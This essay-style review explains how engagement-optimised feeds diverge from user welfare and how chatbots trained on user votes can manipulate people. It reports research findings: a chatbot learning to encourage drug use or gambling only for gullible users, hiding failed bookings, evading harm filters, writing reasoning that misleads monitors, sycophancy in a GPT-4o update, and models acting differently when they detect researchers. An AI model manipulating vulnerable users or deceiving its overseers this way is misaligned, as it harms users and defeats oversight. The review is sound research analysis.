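The model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self can decide whether to leave.

Four numbers describe the content and the user's alternatives:

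| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more |
| W | Value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes |
| q | Probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| p | Probability that an item hooks the impulsive self |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so they define utility as what the reflective self gains from a visit compared with spending the time elsewhere.

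Leo enjoys his late-night videos at first. After each one, there is a probability of 1 − q that he has had enough, so he enjoys 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each is worth v − W more to him than the alternative, so his total gain from them is (v − W)/(1 − q).

Once he has had enough, he can leave only when a video fails to hook him. The last video he wanted may already fail to do so, in which case he stops at once. He watches at least one unwanted video with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which makes p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average. Each gives him nothing and costs him W. Adding everything up gives

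expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self knows roughly what a visit is worth. If the first formula is negative, Leo stays away, and his utility and session length are both zero.

The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
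| Original videos | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 11 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 19 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0.5 | 19 | 21 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees much the same increase in the length of Leo's sessions whether it makes its videos harder to stop watching or interesting for longer. In the first case, his sessions grow from 11 videos to 19 and he loses almost all the benefit. In the second, they grow to 21 and his benefit more than doubles.

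At p = 0.92, a visit would be worth −1.5 to Leo, so he quits. He breaks even at p = 10/11, or about 0.91, where he watches 20 videos on average. A company that kept raising p for as long as engagement grew would end up at this point. Its engagement would rise steadily until Leo deleted the app, which may be why people who announce that they are quitting social media are often among its heaviest users.

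### When engagement is a good guide

Engagement can be a good guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, the content that maximises engagement is also close to the best for users.

They also prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Padding has the second effect. With p at zero and W still 1, ten repair videos worth 2 each give Leo a utility of 10. If the same repair is stretched over twenty videos worth 1.2 each, his utility falls to 4, even though he watches twice as many videos, none of them on impulse.

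Removing everything moreish would not be ideal either, because people may also enjoy what hooks them. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.9 and W at 1. Leo's utility then rises from 10 when p is zero to about 14.7 when p is 0.68, then falls to zero when p is about 0.95. Over that range, his sessions keep getting longer, from 10 videos to more than 29.

Both design and content affect p. Autoplay raises p by giving the reflective self fewer chances to step in, and a suggested break lowers it. A menu can also raise p. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of hooking Leo, a menu of five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), so adding options can reduce his control.

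### Paying for a time limit

Experiments can help measure how much of people's use is unwanted. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they always stopped when they wanted to.

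The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day (39%). Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit that strengthens with use.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would have used social media 31% (48 minutes a day) less without self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

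In the two-selves model, 31% of Leo's viewing is unwanted when q is 0.9 and p is about 0.82. With v at 2 and W at 1, he still gains about 5.4 from each visit. The model doesn't include habits, so the comparison with the economists' work is loose, but the result fits another of their conclusions, that people can overuse something and still benefit from it. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, and cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

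The participants had answered Facebook advertisements, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and they think that only offering the feature would have had less effect. Using social media less improved well-being only a little. The paid group's score rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and the smaller rise in the group with time limits could have been chance.

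### Feeds compared with what users say they want

Time limits show that people want to watch less, but not whether they would choose different posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) by comparing Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown to each of 806 American users, and asked those users whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

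Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), and rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Yet the algorithm has a large effect on how much people read. In an older comparison, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the algorithmic feed. The extra reading is therefore weak evidence of how much people value what they read.

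*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way this gap can arise. The study asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that did not. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they also replied to posts that clashed with their values. Although replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them.

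A simplified ranking formula shows how a rare action can have this effect. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes one that gives 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, multiplies each by the predicted probability of that action, and deducts points for things like clickbait. Suppose Maya has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of commenting on it. She has only a 5% chance of liking a post that infuriates her, but a 20% chance of commenting on it. If nothing else differs, the photo scores 0.36 and the infuriating post scores 0.65, so Maya sees the post first.

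Epstein and colleagues observed the feeds without changing them, so they cannot be sure that replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed with the explanation. In a response included in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of infuriating posts. According to Bier, X had recently given this prediction fifteen times more weight for friends' posts, which cut such content by an order of magnitude. If so, the 2024 data describe a feed that has since changed, but outsiders would need new data to confirm his account.

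Users would apparently choose quite different feeds for themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people re-rank their feeds with sliders for 19 values. The rank correlation between the old and new orders averaged 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but it ranged from −0.57 to 0.67 across feeds.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that showed fewer toxic posts and gave less prominence to people who post constantly. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

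### Learning from whether people come back

Platforms could improve on session length as a measure by also counting how many people open the app, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming.

Companies care about long-term use but seldom wait to measure it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The experts agreed that changes that increase short-term use rarely reduce long-term use. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

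The exceptions include changes to content quality, which is where one would look for them based on the two-selves model. Facebook once removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

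However, these companies were still measuring use. In the model, a company that knew exactly when Leo would quit could hold p just below 0.91, so that he would keep coming back but gain almost nothing. The risk of losing users gives a company a reason not to make them worse off than they would be without the app, but it may not be a reason to do much more.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer what users value from the timing of their return visits. In its model, each visit makes another more likely for a while, partly through impulse and partly because the user got something worthwhile from it. The effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of value. If a user tends to return within the hour after watching prank videos, but returns for weeks after watching guitar lessons, the model infers that the user values the lessons more.

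The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, enough data would separate the two effects. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the method assumes that impulse fades faster than value. So far they have tested it only on synthetic data, and they say that it does not cover long-term addiction. That gap is serious because heavy use probably has lasting effects, and the program could mistake a habit for something Leo values. The participants whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down on social media were still using it less even weeks later.

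Platforms already rank content by some measures of whether users come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a 2025 paper, describes a test at Pinterest in which researchers trained the site's recommender to predict which items people would revisit. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by about 1%. The test did not measure whether people were pleased that they had come back.

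### Asking people, and allowing for temptation

Companies can also ask users directly. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, found that five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop used surveys about single items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Few people see these surveys, so platforms train programs to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions may be good enough to improve a feed on average, but they are a poor guide to whether Leo wants the next video.

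A company could learn what kind of content its platform has by asking a small sample of users how satisfied they feel after sessions of different lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater than p. The company could then use the answers to decide how far to trust its engagement data.

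Knowing what people value is not enough to decide what to recommend to them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. That person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is how appealing it looks. People choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose Leo gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6, and his evening offers these options:

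| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If Leo would otherwise scroll, recommending only the documentary doesn't help, because he scrolls anyway and gets a value of 1. Recommending the comedy gets him 5. Adding the documentary doesn't increase that, because he would choose the comedy over it. But if he would otherwise study, the platform should recommend nothing, since even the documentary would tempt him away from something better. An engagement-based system isn't rewarded for getting him back to studying.

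Anwar and colleagues estimate the two values by comparing what people choose with how they later rate it, assuming that people give enrichment more weight in ratings than in choices. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, their method did better than recommending either what people choose or only what is most enriching. However, the platform also has to know something about what each user would do instead, which for Leo could mean knowing when his exams are.

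Users who see that a recommender has misread them can try to correct it through their behaviour, but they have to give something up to do so. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a 2025 paper on how users can steer a recommender, describes someone who opens a music app at work to hear calm music, while the app gets longer sessions by playing something catchier. If the user opens the app regardless, the algorithm gains nothing by changing. To steer it, the user has to use the app less often, which also means hearing less calm music.

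### Whether the reflective self is the real one

All these methods can be challenged for giving priority to what people want on reflection. Leo may say in a survey that he wants documentaries because he would like to be the kind of person who watches them. He may feel guilty about watching videos late only because other people disapprove. If that is his only free time, his impulse to watch may be a better guide to what he needs than his judgment on reflection.

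The usual defence of reflection comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people are most themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Brown illustrates this with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but wants to be a painter. But she may have first wanted to paint when a colleague asked whether she saw herself practising law for ever. Critics in the tradition of Nietzsche would say that she began to create a self in that conversation rather than discovering a true one. Brown accepts that people partly construct such desires, but replies that they still need to understand themselves to construct ones that suit them.

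If reflection partly creates what people want, a feed can shape the preferences that a platform would use to judge the feed. According to Nature Asia (2026), people whom researchers assigned to X's algorithmic feed used the site more and adopted more conservative policy priorities. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views. A platform could therefore change what users want on reflection and then satisfy those new preferences perfectly. Some researchers try to solve this problem with penalties for changing users' preferences.

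People can also endorse a narrow range of content. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side did not fall. There were only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to show instead.

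Disputes about the true self matter less when a person has already chosen how to handle the conflict. If Leo sets a limit of 30 minutes a day, the platform does not have to guess which self to obey unless he later overrides the limit. To test which decision people would stand by, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants limits that they could override immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

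A delay helps because temptation may pass in a few minutes. If Leo asks for more time and then goes to bed during the wait, the request was probably an impulse. If he waits 20 minutes and still wants to watch, he may have a good reason, such as a day off tomorrow. A limit with no override would stop him either way, and he might abandon the tool. The built-in limits on Apple and Google phones have mostly let people override them immediately.

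Such commitments cannot settle every case. About 42% of the participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and many of them may have no conflict to resolve. Others don't foresee the conflict, since participants consistently underestimated how much they would use social media in future. Teenagers may not yet have settled views on how much is good for them. People who set no limit are not necessarily content, because platforms tend to put these tools deep in their settings, where few people use them. Regular prompts to set a limit would help, and some proposed rules on addictive design would require them. But even with a limit, the platform would still choose what Leo sees in those 30 minutes.

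## A chatbot trained on user approval learns whom it can sway

A recommender chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new reply for each person and can fit it to anything that person has revealed. Companies can also train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, which are a more direct signal than engagement. These ratings are free to collect and come from the person who asked the question, but that person may be lonely, tempted or too tired to doubt a flattering answer.

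In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot trained on such votes can learn to recognise the few users who reward harmful replies, and to give harmful replies mainly to them. A chatbot has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the rater who will judge it.

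### Four settings and a training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to many users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely, and used the new version in the next round. They stopped when ratings no longer rose.

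Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated about 128,000 opening situations across four settings. This was enough that none was repeated, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising replies.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
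| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harmful replies. Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same way.

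Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were artificial. The booking tool failed every time, which real ones do not, and users in the advice setting who took the risk always enjoyed it, which raised their later ratings. The booking result probably depends least on unusual users. Users cannot see when a request to an airline's computer fails, so almost anyone might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that hides the failure.

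### Harm for one user in fifty

Many real people in the therapy setting would prefer honest advice to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Claude wrote profiles of susceptible users suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the model playing them rewarded encouragement. The other profiles described independent people, who rewarded good advice. The chatbot received each profile as notes from its memory of earlier conversations.

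Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In one comparison, a man three days off methamphetamine asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users whether to take some to stay awake at work. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urged him to find other ways to cope when the profile described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

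An invented example shows why training leads to this result. Suppose Leo and Maya each ask a chatbot whether to call in sick and stay in bed. Leo wants permission, so he rates an encouraging reply 9 and an honest one 5. Maya wants a frank opinion, so she rates the encouraging reply 2 and the honest one 8. Of 1,000 users, 20 rate replies as Leo does and 980 as Maya does.

The chatbot's average rating is 7.94 if it is honest with everyone and 2.14 if it encourages everyone. If it encourages the 20 and is honest with the 980, the average is 8.02, the highest possible. That is only 0.08 points more than it gets by being honest with everyone, but no rating counts against this strategy, because Leo rates the chatbot before he finds out what his boss thinks.

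The chatbot also has to recognise Leo. If p is its estimate of the probability that a user rates replies the way Leo does, an encouraging reply earns 9p + 2(1 − p) on average and an honest one earns 5p + 8(1 − p). Encouragement earns more only when p is above 0.6. Since only 2% of users rate replies this way, the chatbot needs strong evidence to raise its estimate above 0.6, and the profiles in the experiment provided that evidence.

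Williams and colleagues also tested the chatbot without such evidence at the start. Both kinds of user began with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. However, half of all users in this test were susceptible. A clue that appears in 75% of susceptible users and 20% of others raises the probability that a user is susceptible from 50% to 79%, but from 2% to only 7%. Getting from 2% past 60% would take four independent clues of that strength. A single conversation might not contain four, though months of stored conversations could.

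In another variant, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. A chatbot can therefore exploit a weakness without representing it, if it has other information about users, such as their favourite colour, that predicts who will reward a harmful reply.

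### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with susceptible users. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

The content of the tests explains much of this. In one, the model answers quiz questions that come with a hint about what the user believes. In another, it comments on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems, and in the toxicity test it completes unfinished sentences. None of the tests includes a dependent person who wants permission to gamble, so a model that misbehaves only with such people won't misbehave on them.

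A test that used realistic conversations could still miss the problem if testers reported only an average. A chatbot that harmed every susceptible user and nobody else would have a harm rate of 2%, which might look like scattered mistakes. Testers would have to compare results for different kinds of user and know which kinds to compare.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a few hundred malicious user votes could lastingly change what a small model asserted while hardly affecting its score on a standard test of general ability.

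### What safety training and filters achieved

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training as the model learned from users. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The models did score better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

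They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and discard harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully. In another, they gave it written principles to apply. In a third, it rated harm on a five-point scale, and they discarded anything above 2. Another version used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harm, but no version worked best across all the settings.

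In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter's input showed that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but they would be much less likely to discover that they had stayed at home because of a software error.

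Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and then produced replies that the filter would have rejected. A filter can therefore classify individual conversations well and still leave enough borderline ones to train harmful behavior.

### Harm justified by the user's welfare

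Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. Training had not included written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded any particular justification. Even so, the model almost always wrote that a harmful reply would be good for the user. In the methamphetamine case, it wrote that it had a duty as a therapist to help the man feel worthy and hopeful, and that it would leave out the drug's dangers. It rarely stated a harmful motive without appealing to the user's welfare.

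The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. When they asked the model whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no, so asking about its principles would not have revealed what it did with particular users.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. The researchers read examples and did not measure how often each justification appeared. They also instructed the model to keep asking itself why it had a goal, because milder instructions produced only vague claims about helping. A model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its reply. Still, someone monitoring the reasoning for signs of ill will would have found mostly expressions of concern.

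### How much simulated users can show

The experiments used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues say that deploying their models to real users would have been costly and, in settings like therapy, perhaps unethical. They argue that the simulated users need not resemble most people, because even if only a small minority responds well to harmful replies, training still rewards the chatbot for finding them.

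This reply answers only part of the objection. The researchers simulated both the susceptible minority and the signs that identified it, which they had Claude write. Real people who are easily swayed may not show it so clearly. The chatbot may also have learned to please a language model playing a gullible person, and that model's ratings could differ from a real person's.

A study by Jiaxin Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, provides some evidence from real people for the broader concern. It found that training on ratings led language models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. The evaluators were judging factual questions and code, so the study provides little evidence about emotional dependence.

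Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how easily an AI agent can push people towards bad decisions. They randomly assigned 233 people to discuss hypothetical financial or emotional problems with one of three agents. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The neutral agent tried to help, the manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had such a goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

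| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The differences from the neutral agent were between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's h, which compares two proportions. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The listed tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched, so giving the agent a goal was apparently enough to produce the effect.

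The participants' opinions of the agents matter more for training on votes. In the financial problems, 87% of people found the manipulative agent helpful and 79% found the one with tactics helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral agent. In the emotional problems, the figures were 86%, 76% and 87%. Most people did not notice that an agent was working against them, so a thumbs-up is poor evidence that advice was good. But the neutral agent was rated helpful most often in both kinds of problem, so on these averages alone, training on approval would have favoured it, particularly for financial advice.

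The averages could hide a minority who preferred the manipulative agents, which is the group that matters in the simulation. The study gives only slight evidence of who might be in that group. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options (p = 0.03), but the researchers examined several traits, so this could be chance. They also excluded people with conditions that might make them vulnerable to distress, and nobody stood to lose real money. The experiment shows that ordinary people are easy to mislead, but not that a chatbot could tell from their votes or messages who is easiest to mislead.

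### Real votes and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward in training. It had also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

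This is the best evidence from outside a simulation that votes can push a chatbot in the direction Williams and colleagues described. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report what would have happened without the votes. Users' stored memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

The company's checks failed in similar ways to the public tests in the simulation. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. Users' votes had helped train the model, so their approval was a weak independent check on it.

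OpenAI noticed the problem soon after the full release because the change affected the chatbot's default personality, which everyone saw. In its account, OpenAI does not mention any special treatment of susceptible users. A chatbot that flattered only 2% of people would have been much harder to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2% would have been 10 million people.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with Leo, who by the end of the week might regret staying in bed. It would help less with someone who has come to depend on the chatbot's approval and remains satisfied.

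### What language models represent about their users

To treat Leo and Maya differently, a chatbot must somehow represent the difference between them internally. Researchers often look for such representations with probes, simple programs designed to predict a fact about the user from a model's internal activity. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues reported probes that predicted users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from Llama-2-Chat's internal activity with 94% to 98% accuracy.

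*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) showed that this is weaker evidence than it seems. A program that looked only at short sequences of text in the same conversations, without looking at the model, was right 92% to 98% of the time. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the wording revealed those attributes. The probes could have detected this wording even if the model had formed no view of the user. Garg says the results neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

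A better test is to change the suspected trace and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* did this with three small open models, using two copies of each. One copy receives a whole conversation, while the other receives only a question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high, and 128 numbers computed from the first copy's internal activity. Training adjusts how those numbers are computed and inserted until both copies give the same answers.

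The researchers then edited the numbers. When they changed a user's apparent income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper travel. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. But the targeted edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so they did not isolate each attribute cleanly.

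*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* also covers models' beliefs about traits closer to capacity limits, including whether a user seems stressed or sad and how much they trust AI. In the models' internal numbers, the direction from sceptical to trusting users was nearly the same as the direction from hostile to friendly ones. Such a model might have difficulty distinguishing a user who is merely polite from one who will believe anything it says.

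Without other evidence, the models assumed the user was an emotionally neutral, middle-income European man with good intentions. Apart from the good intentions, they held most of these assumptions with little confidence. If larger chatbots have similar defaults, they may not distinguish a worn-out person who writes in an ordinary tone from anyone else.

Evidence for larger models is less detailed. Researchers in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread translated the internal activity of Claude models, including Opus 4.6, into text, and the text revealed user traits such as gender. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, warn that an assistant may infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. They trained programs to read a model's inferences about users from its internal activity, which worked better than asking the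 model directly.

Researchers know much less about how such inferences affect people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed users of personalised language models, covers only what people had stated about themselves and leaves the effects of inferred traits to future research.

### Vulnerable customers and newer models

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 language models, some released in 2026, would exploit a weakness that a customer disclosed. Each model first chose between two options in an everyday decision, then received a hidden instruction to promote the option it had not chosen. For example, a model that had recommended a $420 refund for a flight was told to promote a $150 voucher instead. When the customer mentioned that money was tight, the model used that as a reason to take the voucher.

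To separate exploitation from ordinary salesmanship, they wrote each customer message in two versions that differed by one sentence. In one, money was extremely tight, and in the other it was not an issue. They then calculated

targeting = (rise in exploitation when money is tight) − (rise in exploitation when it is not),

where each rise compares replies with and without the hidden instruction. Across nine open models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. For the newest Gemini model in the study, Gemini-3.6-Flash, it was 21.6 and 19.4 points.

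Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do so. But the models exploited customers who said they did not understand the subject slightly less than those who said they did. Two newer GPT models showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers. GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less when customers were short of money, and once advised a customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. Newer models therefore do not all behave alike, and developers can apparently prevent this kind of targeting.

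The models in this study received their goal in an instruction rather than learning it from votes, so the study does not replicate Williams and colleagues' result. It does show that many recent models can adapt an argument to a person's weakness when doing so serves their goal. It measured only what the models wrote, not whether real customers would have followed the advice.

The 2024 result still shows what training on user votes can reward. Its arithmetic does not depend on the model's age or size, and recent models probably recognise clues about their users at least as well as Llama-3-8B did. The GPT-4o update makes it more plausible that votes distort a commercial chatbot's behaviour. But it is uncertain how often real users reward harmful replies, and whether a chatbot could identify a 2% minority from ordinary conversation. Developers also combine votes with other rewards, which may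 outweigh the small gain from targeting a few people.

Outsiders can check for some kinds of targeting. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's disclosure from other sales talk. The programs were right 83% of the time when they were given both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose language models without this training were right at most 62% of the time. The programs did worse on kinds of weakness missing from their training data. When the hidden instruction told a model to sound neutral, the programs were little better than chance at telling whether the company had set the goal, unless they had been trained on disguised examples.

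An auditor could also send a chatbot matched messages and compare the replies, as Jiang and colleagues did. But Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher, so an auditor should use accounts and a writing style that resemble those of ordinary users.

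Choosing which messages to compare is harder. Pairs that differ in distress or poverty would have revealed nothing about the chatbot that sorted people by favourite colour. An auditor looking for a clue that nobody has thought of would need to search the conversations and votes that trained the model, which normally only the developer has.

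## Training objectives meant to stop a system exploiting people's limits

Audits can catch a system that has learned to exploit people, but some researchers would rather prevent this by changing the training objective so that it doesn't reward exploitation. This is difficult because a system can use the same knowledge of a person's weaknesses to help or harm them.

### Steering a partner in a kitchen

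Hong and colleagues built an agent with this kind of knowledge for their cooking game. The agent earned double reward for soups made only from tomatoes. In the recorded games it learned from, one player knew about the bonus, while the other knew only that they were missing information. A neural network condensed recent moves into a few numbers that represented the partner's hidden strategy, and training adjusted the network so that these numbers helped predict what would happen next. The agent used the numbers to decide when to interfere. It stood in its partner's way when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, and went back to cooking once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

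Ten people played with this agent and with several alternatives. It earned more reward than the others, and its games went much better at the end than at the start. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents did about equally well, so the agent's advantage with real people seems to come from changing how the people played.

In a separate experiment, another agent earned more when its partner delivered the soup. The agent put a plate down beside its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. No player in the recorded games had used this tactic. The agent learned it by combining games in which people put plates down with games in which people picked up nearby plates. Removing examples of manipulation from the training data may therefore not stop a system from learning to manipulate.

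Training would reward the same blocking if the bonus were for something that made the partner lose points. Hong and colleagues call influence a double-edged sword and give the time people waste on social media as an example of influence with the wrong objective.

### When influence overrides what a person wants

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a formal test for harmful influence. A system's action overrides a person's preferences if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, measured by their own reward function:

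regret of an action = value to the person of the system's best available action − value to the person of this action.

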